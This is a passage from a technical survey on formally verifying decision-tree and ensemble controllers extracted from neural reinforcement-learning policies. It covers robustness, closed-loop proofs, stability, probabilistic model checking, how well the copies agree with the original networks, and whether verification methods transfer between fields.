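When each test involves one quantity, the calculation also works by hand. Suppose that people are present, the room reads 20.3 °C and the outdoor temperature is 6 °C. One leaf with a different setpoint applies when the room is below 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C. The room reading is 0.3 °C from that range and the outdoor reading is 1 °C from it. Both readings would have to be wrong to reach the leaf, so the distance to it is the larger gap, 1 °C. Another such leaf applies from a room temperature of 20.8 °C upward, whatever the outdoor temperature,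 and is 0.5 °C away. If no other leaf is closer, the robustness at this state is 0.5 °C. Because the same ε applies to every quantity, it makes sense to rescale them first so that one unit means a comparable sensor error in each.

Checking robustness requires no model of the environment, so Bastani and colleagues could do it for Atari Pong, whose equations they did not have. At five random states, the 769-node tree tolerated input errors of 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took under three seconds. For a neural network with the same inputs, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

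Results from five states are little evidence about the rest. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a policy that always chooses the same action is perfectly robust but may be useless.

### Unrolling the loop into constraints

The simplest way to verify a closed loop is to write out every step as a set of constraints and ask a solver whether a failure fits them. Suppose a very small tree turns the heating on below 20 °C and off otherwise. As in the earlier example, the room gains one degree per quarter-hour with the heating on and loses half a degree with it off. The specification is that a room starting between 20 and 21 °C never falls below 19.5 °C. For two steps, the constraints are:

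- 20 ≤ T₀ ≤ 21
- T₁ = T₀ + 1 if T₀ < 20, otherwise T₁ = T₀ − 0.5
- T₂ = T₁ + 1 if T₁ < 20, otherwise T₂ = T₁ − 0.5
- T₁ < 19.5 or T₂ < 19.5

The last line is the opposite of the specification. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the specification holds for every starting temperature in the range, including those that no test would have tried. Here there is no solution. T₁ is at least 19.5, and if it is below 20, the room then warms to at least 20.5. If T₁ is 20 or more, the room cools to no less than 19.5.

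This proof covers only half an hour. To cover all future time, engineers look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. The range from 19.5 to 21 °C is one, because in a single step a room in this range warms to between 20.5 and 21 °C if it is below 20 °C, and otherwise cools to between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Checking that step is enough to prove that a room starting in the range never leaves it.

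Bastani and colleagues used the same idea for their toy version of Pong. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle guards the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Their invariant is that a ball starting in the upper half of the field returns there within 40 steps. The proof covers only balls with a vertical speed of at least one unit per step, which take at most 40 steps to travel down the whole field and back up. Both the bounces and the tree's tests divide the states into regions where the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the solver Z3 can handle the constraints.

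The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in simulation, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. From this example, Bastani and colleagues identified a region of states where the tree chose a clearly poor move, and added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer move there. The alternative was the longer paddle mentioned earlier, nine units instead of eight. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and every run took less than five seconds.

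Cart-pole was harder to verify because Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for it and its equations are not linear. They therefore checked only the first ten steps, which last a fifth of a second at the usual rate of 50 decisions per second, and replaced the equations with linear ones that are accurate while the pole is nearly upright. With these approximations, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for those ten steps from any starting state in which the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all within 0.05 of zero.

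Later work indicates that a ten-step proof can guarantee little. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify them for 200 steps, also requiring the cart to stay on its track. None of the trees passed, and sampling found actual runs that failed for 20 of them. They examined three of the trees more closely, along with three trees trained directly on the reward. All six had near-maximal rewards and passed the ten-step check. One of the extracted trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 random runs would have about a 0.01% chance of exposing the fault.

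### Stability

Keeping the pole from falling is a weaker requirement than bringing it to rest. In control theory, a system is stable around a goal state if it converges to that state from every starting point in a surrounding region, called the region of attraction. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, V is the marble's energy.

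A room with a proportional heater is a simple case. Let x be the gap between the room's temperature and its target, and suppose the heater and the heat losses together shrink the gap according to dx/dt = −0.5x. The function V = x² then changes at the rate 2x · dx/dt = −x², which is negative unless x is zero. The room therefore approaches its target from any temperature, and we can show this without solving the equation or simulating the room.

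For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues looked for a function V(s) = sᵀPs, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state's four quantities, where P is a table of weights. They first found weights that work for a linear approximation of the equations, then tested the same V on a more accurate polynomial approximation using sum-of-squares optimization. This technique searches for a way to write an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative, so a computer can check a statement about infinitely many states with a finite calculation. It also finds the largest ρ for which V keeps decreasing throughout the region where V ≤ ρ.

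The tree verified this way was extracted from a conventional planner and had three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and proved stability for all states in which every state variable is within 0.03 of zero. Checking small cells of the state space one by one covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of that volume in over ten minutes.

The proof covers only the polynomial approximation, which Bastani and colleagues call very accurate in practice without bounding its error. It also assumes that the leaf whose box contains the goal stays in control. Bastani and colleagues take the region of attraction to be the overlap between that box and the region where V ≤ ρ, but a pole that starts in this overlap can leave the box before it settles, and another leaf then takes over. A safer choice is the largest region of the form V ≤ ρ that fits inside the box, since the system cannot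 leave such a region.

### How hard the closed-loop problem is

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that, without a time limit, it is undecidable whether a system controlled by a decision tree reaches its goal while avoiding all bad states. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such system, even when each action only adds fixed amounts to the state.

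The proof uses a tree to simulate a computer. Two of the state's quantities act as counters, and a third holds the number of the current instruction in a program. The tree's tests find that instruction, and the action in the leaf carries it out. For "add one to the first counter", the action adds 1 to the first counter, 0 to the second and 1 to the instruction number. An instruction that depends on whether a counter is zero needs one more test. Computer scientists have long known that a machine with two counters can run any program and that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A general method for verifying trees would be such an algorithm, so none can exist.

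With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes solvable but remains hard. Schilling and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete for the same simple dynamics. This means that an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of runs and steps to consider, since an algorithm can save memory by following one run at a time and forgetting the earlier steps.

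These worst-case results rule out a tool that works for every tree, but verifying a particular tree, such as the one for toy Pong, may still take only seconds.

### Following sets of states

Unrolling checks the system only at the moments when the controller acts, so it would miss a drone that left its safe corridor after one decision and returned before the next. Schilling and colleagues developed a continuous-time method that follows a whole set of states and records everything the set passes through.

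The two-action heating rule shows how one round of the method works. Suppose the room could be anywhere between 19.8 and 20.4 °C, and its temperature changes steadily during the quarter-hour. The tree's test at 20 °C splits this set in two. The part below 20 °C gets heating, passes through 19.8 to 21 °C and ends between 20.8 and 21 °C. The other part gets no heating, passes through 19.5 to 20.4 °C and ends between 19.5 and 19.9 °C. The method checks the temperatures along the way against the specification and starts the next round from the two final sets. If a set lies entirely on one side of a test, it doesn't need to be split.

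For nonlinear equations, the exact sets of reachable states are too complicated to compute. Schilling and colleagues enclose them in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the error. The enclosure contains every reachable state, so a proof of safety is valid. A reported violation, however, may be a false alarm, because the enclosure can include an unsafe state that the system never reaches. Each split adds some error, which accumulates over time.

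The method can also prove results that hold beyond its time limit. If a round produces only states that earlier rounds have already covered, later rounds cannot reach any new states, so the result holds forever. The undecidability result implies that this cannot always happen, but it did for a five-node cart-pole tree. Schilling and colleagues proved that under this tree the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians. The proof does not show that the cart stays on its track, because the states repeated only in the angle and the angular velocity, the two quantities that the tree tests.

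The largest example that Schilling and colleagues verified was a 177-node tree that steers a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through a corridor in 30 decisions. The proof took less than seven minutes on a laptop. An earlier proof for the neural network that the tree imitates had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and took between 10 and 59 minutes for each. The size of a tree did not reliably predict how hard it was to verify. In the worst case, each set of reachable states splits at every step into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so ten leaves and 25 steps could produce 10²⁵ sets, but most sets meet only one leaf. According to Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty depends mostly on how often the reachable states straddle one of the tree's thresholds. They could not verify a cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

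König and colleagues use a similar method for controllers that act in discrete steps. They represent the reachable states as boxes and compute their exact intersections with the leaf boxes. They then calculate where each piece moves, rounding its limits outward, and discard any box that lies inside another box with the same action. The main obstacle is memory. On cart-pole, they could verify their starting policies for an average of 64 of the required 200 steps.

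A failed proof can also help improve the policy. When a set of states reaches a bad state, the method traces the set back several steps and retrains the tree from the rare states found there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe to at least 93, compared with 85 for the same retraining without counterexamples. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and no tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, retraining with counterexamples produced a policy that provably reaches the hilltop from every starting position in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 without them, so much of the gain came from training and verifying again.

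*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also starts from failed proofs, but uses them to identify which decisions need correcting. It builds the corrections into the controller and verifies the corrected controller. The controller then doesn't need a shield, which is a run-time check that replaces actions that violate a specification.

### Policies made of many trees

A tree ensemble adds up the scores that several trees give to each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Ensembles often imitate an oracle better than one small tree, but they are harder to verify because the action depends on a combination of leaves. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16¹⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

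Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by whether a few statements are true of them. For example, "the room is below 20 °C" and "people are present" divide the states of an office into four groups. A solver built for tree ensembles then finds which groups the policy can move between, counting a move if even one state in the first group allows it. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for unlimited time.

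If such a chain exists, it may be spurious. One state may allow the move from group A to group B, and a different state the move from B to C, so that no actual run goes from A to C. The method then adds a statement that separates the two states and tries again. Jain and colleagues verified most of their ensembles much faster than the neural networks they imitated. Some proofs took seconds, while those for the corresponding networks exceeded the 12-hour limit. Most of the ensembles chose the same action as the network in nearly every state.

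When every quantity takes only whole-number values in a fixed range, a verifier can compute the reachable states exactly. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that save space by sharing identical parts. The search starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states that the policy can reach in one step. It stops when it finds a bad state or no new states. The number of states is finite, so the search must stop, and the undecidability result does not apply.

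On 30 benchmark policies, at least one version of this search settled 29 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. On one case that both methods settled, the search took 12 seconds and predicate abstraction took 35 minutes. The fastest version works out the policy's choices only for the states it has just reached. The safety of the remaining policy is unknown, but the search showed that no run of up to 28 steps leads to a bad state. Many of the small problems took a few seconds with either method. The benchmarks are planning puzzles and logistics tasks, which are easier to describe with whole numbers than temperatures or angles are.

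### Computing a probability

In many systems, chance prevents any policy from ruling out every bad outcome, so a useful specification limits the probability of such outcomes. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must, with a probability of at least 0.99, reach its goal without colliding on the way. In model-checking notation, this is P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

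Probabilistic model checking starts from a Markov decision process with known probabilities. A policy fixes the action in each state, which leaves a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. Suppose the robot has four states. It starts in a corridor, must pass through a doorway, and ends up either at the goal or in a collision. If its policy is to go through the doorway at full speed, the probabilities are as follows.

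| From | To corridor | To doorway | To goal | To collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Doorway | 0.28 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Let c be the probability of an eventual collision from the corridor and d the same probability from the doorway. From the goal it is 0, and in the collision state it is 1. Each probability is the average of the probabilities one step later:

c = 0.10c + 0.90d
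d = 0.28c + 0.70 · 0 + 0.02 · 1

The first equation gives c = d. Putting this into the second gives 0.72d = 0.02, so d = 1/36, or about 2.8%. This is higher than the 2% risk of a single attempt at the doorway because the robot sometimes has to go back and try again. The probability of reaching the goal safely is 35/36, or about 97.2%, so the policy violates the specification.

Suppose the robot can also go through the doorway slowly. When it does, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, stays in the doorway with probability 0.495 and collides with probability 0.005. The equation becomes d = 0.495d + 0.005, which gives 1/101, or about 0.99%. The probability of reaching the goal safely is 100/101, or about 99.01%, and the specification holds. If these are the only two actions, 1/101 is the lowest collision risk that any policy can achieve, so meeting a stricter limit of 0.5% would require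 a different robot or a wider door.

Such a narrow pass would be hard to confirm by simulation. The risk is only about 0.0001 below the limit of 0.01, and it would take about a million runs to reduce the standard error, the typical error of the estimate, to the size of that gap. An and colleagues use simulation to check their rule about a room staying comfortable, so their result is a statistical estimate. Gross uses the model checker Storm, which computes the probability from the whole chain with only a small numerical error.

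A similar tool can handle systems with a very large number of states because it builds only the part of the chain that the policy can reach. It starts in the initial state, computes the policy's action, adds the possible next states and repeats this for each of them. It needs only the policy's action in each state, so it works for a neural network as well as for a tree. The number of states is still the main limit. Six quantities with 20 values each make 64 million combinations, and continuous quantities have to be rounded to a grid first.

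Computing an exact probability can also reveal faults that comparing actions does not. Gross had large language models write the weights of small policy networks and then correct them against a list of optimal actions. In one run, the corrections raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the network no longer met a safety requirement it had met before. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

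## What a proof about the extracted policy says about the original controller

The proofs described so far concern trees. Their implications for the oracle depend on whether the tree or the oracle runs the system and on how closely the two agree. Engineers have four options, each with its own guarantee.

| What engineers do | Controller in service | What the proof covers | What remains unproved |
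|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the extracted policy | Extracted policy | The controller in service | That it performs as well as the oracle |
| Keep the oracle and use the copy as an explanation | Oracle | The copy only | How the oracle behaves |
| Prove that the oracle and the copy agree | Oracle | The oracle, wherever the agreement holds | States outside that region |
| Verify the network itself | Oracle | The oracle | Specifications that the solver cannot settle |

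If the tree replaces the oracle, the proof about the tree applies directly, and fidelity hardly matters because a tree that meets its specification and earns enough reward can act differently from the oracle without harm. But the tree can perform much worse than the oracle. Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree earned little more than half of its oracle's reward.

If the oracle network stays in service and the tree only explains it, a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the oracle, because the two may have different faults. Bastani and colleagues found that the oracle for their toy Pong tree did not share the tree's fault near the edge of the screen, but they could not know whether it had other faults.

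### Why average agreement misleads

People usually trust such an explanation because its fidelity is high, but fidelity is an average, and a single wrong action can decide the outcome. In a 99-step version of the chain task of Bastani and colleagues, a copy that always goes left matches the oracle in 98 steps and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right matches it in only about two-thirds of the steps but earns almost the full reward. As the chain gets longer, the fidelity of the copy that earns nothing approaches 100%.

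The ACAS Xu networks show a similar pattern in a real system, where the lookup tables are the original and the networks are the copies. Boniol and colleagues took one network for each of the five tables and compared its advisories with the table's, counting separately the states where the table gives "clear of conflict" and those where it gives a turn.

| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement where a turn is needed |
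|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

If 95% of the states in a test need no turn, Network 1 has an average fidelity of about 96%, even though it disagrees with the table in more than four out of ten states that do need one. Boniol and colleagues attribute the lower fidelity in those states to their lying in narrow areas with complicated borders, while the "clear of conflict" states form large, uniform areas that are easy to learn. Their comparison covers only five of the 45 networks. It also counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as the same error as no turn, so it does not show how many of the disagreements are dangerous.

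Proofs about these networks do not carry over to the tables either. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties from the original Reluplex study on all five tables, and four fail on at least one table. Reluplex had verified several of these for some of the networks. The Reluplex proofs did not cover all 45 networks, so the two checks differ in scope, but every violation is a real entry in a table.

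The copy's fidelity gives a general bound on the oracle's probability of failure, but the bound is too weak for long runs. If the oracle and the copy start in the same state and face the same chance events, their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. If they disagree in a share ε of the states that the copy reaches, the probability that they disagree within H steps is at most H · ε. The oracle's probability of failure within H steps is therefore at most the copy's plus H · ε.

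For the team of cooperating agents, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports a 2.1% disagreement between the tree and the network, and runs of 200 steps. Multiplying these gives a bound of 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to add no more than 0.1 percentage points, the tree and the network would have to disagree in at most one state in 200,000.

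The study therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated runs. The networks collided in 0.2% of runs and left the permitted area in 1.8%, compared with 0.3% and 2.1% for the trees. Results for properties that require the agents to achieve something together differed by up to 4.4 percentage points. The safety results were close partly because about 68% of the disagreements were in crowded areas and only 7% were in states where a collision was near. In ACAS Xu, by contrast, the disagreements are concentrated in the states where the choice matters most, a difference that an average agreement rate does not show.

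More samples do not solve this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 35,000 independently drawn states are enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the true fidelity is at most one percentage point below the measured one. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses a test of this kind before accepting a simple state machine as a copy of a network, and notes that passing it does not establish exact equivalence. The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. If that distribution rarely includes emergencies, the test provides little evidence about them.

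### When a small difference is harmless

If the action is a number, such as a heating power or a steering force, a proof about the copy covers the oracle under two conditions:

- In every state of some region, the oracle's action is within ε of the copy's.
- From every state in that region, any action within ε of the copy's meets the specification and leads to another state in the region.

The loop then always tolerates the oracle's action, so the next state is also in the region. By induction, the oracle stays safe forever if it starts in the region.

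Let x be the gap in degrees between a room and its target, and let the action u change the gap, so that x′ = x + u. The copy chooses u = −0.5x, which halves the gap at every step. The oracle's action differs from the copy's by some amount d of at most ε = 0.1 in either direction. Under the oracle,

x′ = x − 0.5x + d, so |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1

If the gap is at most 0.2, the next gap is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the room stays within this band. From a gap of 1 degree, the upper limit on the gap falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 over the next four steps and approaches 0.2. The 0.2 limit cannot be improved, because an oracle that always adds 0.1 would hold the room exactly 0.2 degrees above the target. A proof that the copy reaches the target thus becomes a proof that the oracle settles within 0.2 degrees of it.

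The same ε can allow much larger errors in another loop. If the copy corrected only a tenth of the gap at each step, the band would be 1 degree wide on each side. If it corrected nothing, the errors could add up without limit. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee that a controller is stable or respects its limits.

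The original result also holds for the oracle under a stronger condition, that the difference shrinks along with the gap. If |d| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x′| ≤ 0.6|x| and the oracle also reaches the target. This is why some stability results for approximate controllers use both the largest error and the rate at which the error can change from state to state.

Control engineers mostly use the argument in the other direction, with a slow planning algorithm as the original and a fast neural network as the copy. They design the planner to tolerate a bounded error in its action, then train a network whose error stays within that bound. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) checks the bound by sampling, which gives high confidence but not certainty. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) requires a network that provably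 stays within the bound.

For a copy extracted from a network, engineers have to do both parts after training. They can add the unknown d, with its limits, to the constraints in the closed-loop proof about the copy. They also have to prove that the network stays within ε in every state of the region, and solvers can already do this for some controllers. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a benchmark based on a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Engineers had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region, plus a margin of error. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 questions about whether the network stays within the margin, which it does in 59 cases. The network has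 about 200,000 parameters but only four inputs, because a second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings.

### Actions from a list need exact agreement

Advisories and dose categories are discrete, so the copy's action cannot be merely close to the oracle's. A proof about the copy covers only what follows from the copy's own actions. If the copy turns left and the oracle turns right in even one state that can occur, the proof does not apply to anything that happens after the oracle's turn. The guarantee applies to the oracle only if both choose the same action in every state that the loop can reach.

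Setpoints lie in between, because they are discrete but ordered. If the room is safe under any setpoint within one degree of the copy's, it is still safe when the copy chooses 21 °C and the oracle chooses 22 °C.

With finitely many states, a program can compare the two policies in each one, as Boniol and colleagues did for the nearly 90 million entries of each ACAS Xu table and their exact copy of it. With continuous readings, engineers can use a network verifier to check, for each leaf of the tree, whether the network chooses that leaf's action everywhere in the leaf's box. The 769-node Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves, so it would need 385 such checks.

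Many of these checks are likely to fail because a network's border between two actions usually runs at an angle, while the tree's follows the axes, leaving thin slivers where the two disagree. The proof covers the network in those slivers only if it shows that both actions are safe there. A proof of this kind establishes a control envelope, a set of safe actions for each state. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes earlier work on collision avoidance that proved an envelope safe for unlimited time. Any network whose actions always lie within the envelope has the same guarantee, whether or not it agrees with a particular copy.

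In the worst case, proving that two networks agree is as hard as verifying one. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that finding a state where two networks' numerical outputs differ by at least ε is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for finding a state where they choose different actions.

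In practice, numerical agreement is easier to prove than agreement on the chosen action. Teuber and colleagues pass a set of inputs through both networks at once and track the difference between them layer by layer. In eight of nine comparisons, this made proofs of numerical agreement typically more than ten times faster, but it did not help prove that the networks choose the same action. Suppose the scores of two networks never differ by more than 0.1. If the first network's best action leads by 0.3, the second network must choose it too. If the lead is only 0.05, the second may choose a different action, and tighter bounds will not help if the networks really differ there. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring agreement only where the first network is confident. Their tool proved over four times as many statements of this kind as a leading general verifier.

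### Verifying the network without a copy

The last option in the table makes extraction unnecessary. The case against it looked strong in 2018, but it was based on running times that are now out of date. In the comparison by Bastani and colleagues, a robustness check took seconds on a tree and sometimes more than an hour on a network.

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 competition, works with guaranteed bounds. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes a safety margin, which must stay positive, as 1.5 minus the outputs of two neurons. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and otherwise zero, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and otherwise zero. Each output is at most 1, so a crude lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. But the outputs are also at most (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, and these two limits always add up to 1.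 The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the property holds for every x.

For a real network, the verifier finds such linear limits for every neuron and combines them across the layers. If the result is too loose, it splits the box of inputs and tries again on each part. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once.

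The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 questions, each about one property of one network. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for each of the first dozen questions.

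Verification is still NP-hard, so no tool can be fast on every network unless P = NP. One benchmark turns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a verification problem for a network with one hidden layer. Any tool that could solve all such problems quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Four tools solved all 100 problems in the benchmark, but the largest problem had only 100 variables. On a benchmark of hard image classifiers, the best tool solved 63% of the problems.

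All of this concerns the verification of single decisions, which Marzari and colleagues call the most mature kind for learned policies. Some tools also map the region where a policy chooses an unsafe action, rather than only giving a yes-or-no answer. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this, and an approximate one found about 91% of the region in 13 seconds. Such a map describes the network itself and gives engineers some of the information they would otherwise want from an explanatory tree.

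Verification over long horizons is much less mature. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for it and name scaling as the main obstacle. According to *Vancomycert*, tools that follow sets of states through a network's control loop give guarantees only for finite periods. Probabilistic model checking can also verify a network directly, as Gross showed for a sepsis treatment policy, but it needs a finite model.

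Another approach checks a single step instead of the whole future. To prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, the verifier only has to show that V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x in a region except the goal, where π is the network's policy and f gives the next state. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the dynamics and V into a single function and use α,β-CROWN to bound it. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 statements of this type for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. No other tool proved any of the 68 that were true.

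The networks in the quadrotor benchmark have just 275 parameters in total, and one of those networks only approximates the drone's dynamics, so the proofs apply to that approximation. The method also needs a suitable V. Engineers often train V and the controller together so that the proof will succeed, but they can't do this for a controller already in service.

### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

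A shield makes it unnecessary to know what the network would do in every state. It uses an environment model to compute in advance which actions are too risky in each state, and it replaces any such action the network chooses. For the robot at the doorway, a shield that blocks full speed keeps the risk of collision below the 1% limit with any network, even an untrained one.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, and the shield has to run on every decision. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small settings with discrete states. A related method in aviation pairs a network with stored corrections for the states where its output differs from the table.

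Shields can be as hard to read as the policies they guard, so extraction is useful here too. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, 2026) builds one decision tree that sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. While the system runs, other small trees explain which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why it rules out the others. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

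### What still favours extraction

One argument for extraction is that network verifiers are complex. An engineer can repeat a leaf-box check by hand because it involves only a few comparisons, whereas a network verifier is a large program that may contain errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in the competition. An early prototype had 955 such cases, the fourth-place tool had 94 and the winner had one. The organizers eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

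A tree is also easier to repair. Adding one test was enough to fix the toy Pong tree. Changing a network's weights to correct its action in one state can change its actions in others, as happened with one of Gross's small networks.

Simple structures have also been easier to check against specifications that compare two readings, such as "when a slower intruder approaches from behind, advise clear of conflict". Boniol and colleagues proved that property for all five ACAS Xu tables, and note that network verifiers usually work with separate limits on each input rather than relations between inputs. That advantage is shrinking, because the competition's new specification language can express linear relations between inputs and properties that involve several networks.

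These benefits come from deploying the tree. If the network stays in service, engineers need a network verifier anyway, and for a rule about single decisions, checking the network directly is simpler than first proving that it agrees with a tree. A copy is more useful for long horizons. Engineers can do the closed-loop proof on the copy, where it is often easier, and use the network verifier only to show that the network's action is close enough to the copy's in each region. The verifier then checks only single decisions, which current tools handle best. The taxiing benchmark grew out of work that approximated a controller in this way.

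## What it means for a method to transfer between fields

A method transfers when engineers use the same extraction or verification procedure in another field, with a new oracle, a new specification and usually a new environment model. Engineers who have checked a decision tree for an office heating system could follow the same steps for an insulin pump, but the pump would need its own tree.

Reusing a trained policy differs from transferring a method, because the same tree or network then runs another system. The new system must have the same state variables and actions. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with probabilistic model checking. In one example, a simulated taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They put the trained policy into taxis with other tank sizes and calculated how likely each one was to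 run out.

A policy can also move from a simulator to a real plant. The task stays the same but the environment changes, so success depends on how closely the simulator resembles the equipment. A similar mismatch can arise during verification, before any equipment is involved. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one model and verify it in another, and Gross and colleagues assume no formal relation between the two. If the models differ, the result holds only for the one used in verification.

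A method can therefore transfer to a field where no learned controller has yet left the simulator.

### What can move

The algorithm is the easiest part of a method to transfer. VIPER, for example, needs only states, the oracle's actions and its Q-values, so the same code runs whether the states describe a ball or a chemical reactor.

The form of a specification transfers too. "The probability of reaching a bad state within a given time is at most p" applies whether the bad state is two drones in the same place, an empty blood bank or a collapsed bridge. For single decisions, Marzari and colleagues describe a common format called VNN-LIB, which sets limits on a network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. Verifiers that read it need no model of the environment, so step-wise verification is easier to transfer than closed-loop verification. The content of a specification does not transfer,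 because each field has to decide which states are bad, over what period, and how much risk is acceptable.

An environment model rarely transfers, even between two problems in the same field. Gross (2026), in a paper also titled *COOL-MC*, modelled the maintenance of three bridges, starting from an earlier published model of a single bridge. The only numbers the new model kept were the deterioration probabilities for four of its ten condition grades.

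A proof covers one policy, one specification and one environment model, so engineers have to run it again if any of these changes. Two kinds of result apply more widely. A theorem about a method, such as the bound for Q-DAGGER, holds in every field that meets its assumptions. A proof that allows for a range of models covers every system within that range.

The two-action heating rule, which turns the heating on below 20 °C, shows how such a range works. The earlier proof assumed that the room gains exactly one degree per quarter-hour with the heating on and loses exactly half a degree with it off. If the gain can instead be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees and the loss anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, a room between 19.4 and 21.2 °C stays between those temperatures. Below 20 °C, it warms to between 20.2 and 21.2 °C. Otherwise, it cools to between 19.4 and 20.9 °C. The proof now applies to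 every room with gains and losses within these limits, including rooms in other buildings, but not to an insulin pump.

### The usual argument for transfer

A method that worked in field A won't necessarily work in field B, even if the two fields have the same mathematical form. People often argue for transfer as though it will. Their two premises, that the method worked in A and that B has the same form, also need qualifying.

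Saying that a method "worked" can mean several things. Gross (2026) applied the tool in *COOL-MC* to a policy that orders platelets, a blood product that expires within about five days. Under that policy, the blood bank had a 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps of the model, compared with about 3 in 10 billion under the best possible policy. The method worked in the sense that it measured the policy's risk, although the policy was far from the best. With VIPER, Bastani and colleagues proved a different kind of property in each of their three main tasks. Someone who hears that VIPER worked on Pong may expect a proof that the tree never loses, but that proof exists only for a toy version of the game.

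The premise about mathematical form is easy to satisfy, because almost any task with repeated decisions can be written as a Markov decision process. COOL-MC's first examples included a frozen lake, a smart electricity grid and a stock market. Choosing a state that contains everything relevant is harder. In Sarkar (2026), *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, the task is to control an insulin pump for people whose bodies no longer make insulin. The glucose sensor lags behind the blood, and insulin under the skin can take hours to absorb and clear, so one reading is of little use for predicting what will happen next. The controller instead uses 36 numbers, which are the glucose readings, insulin doses and meals from the last hour in five-minute steps. A dose acts for longer than an hour, so the system also needs an estimate of the insulin still active in the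 body.

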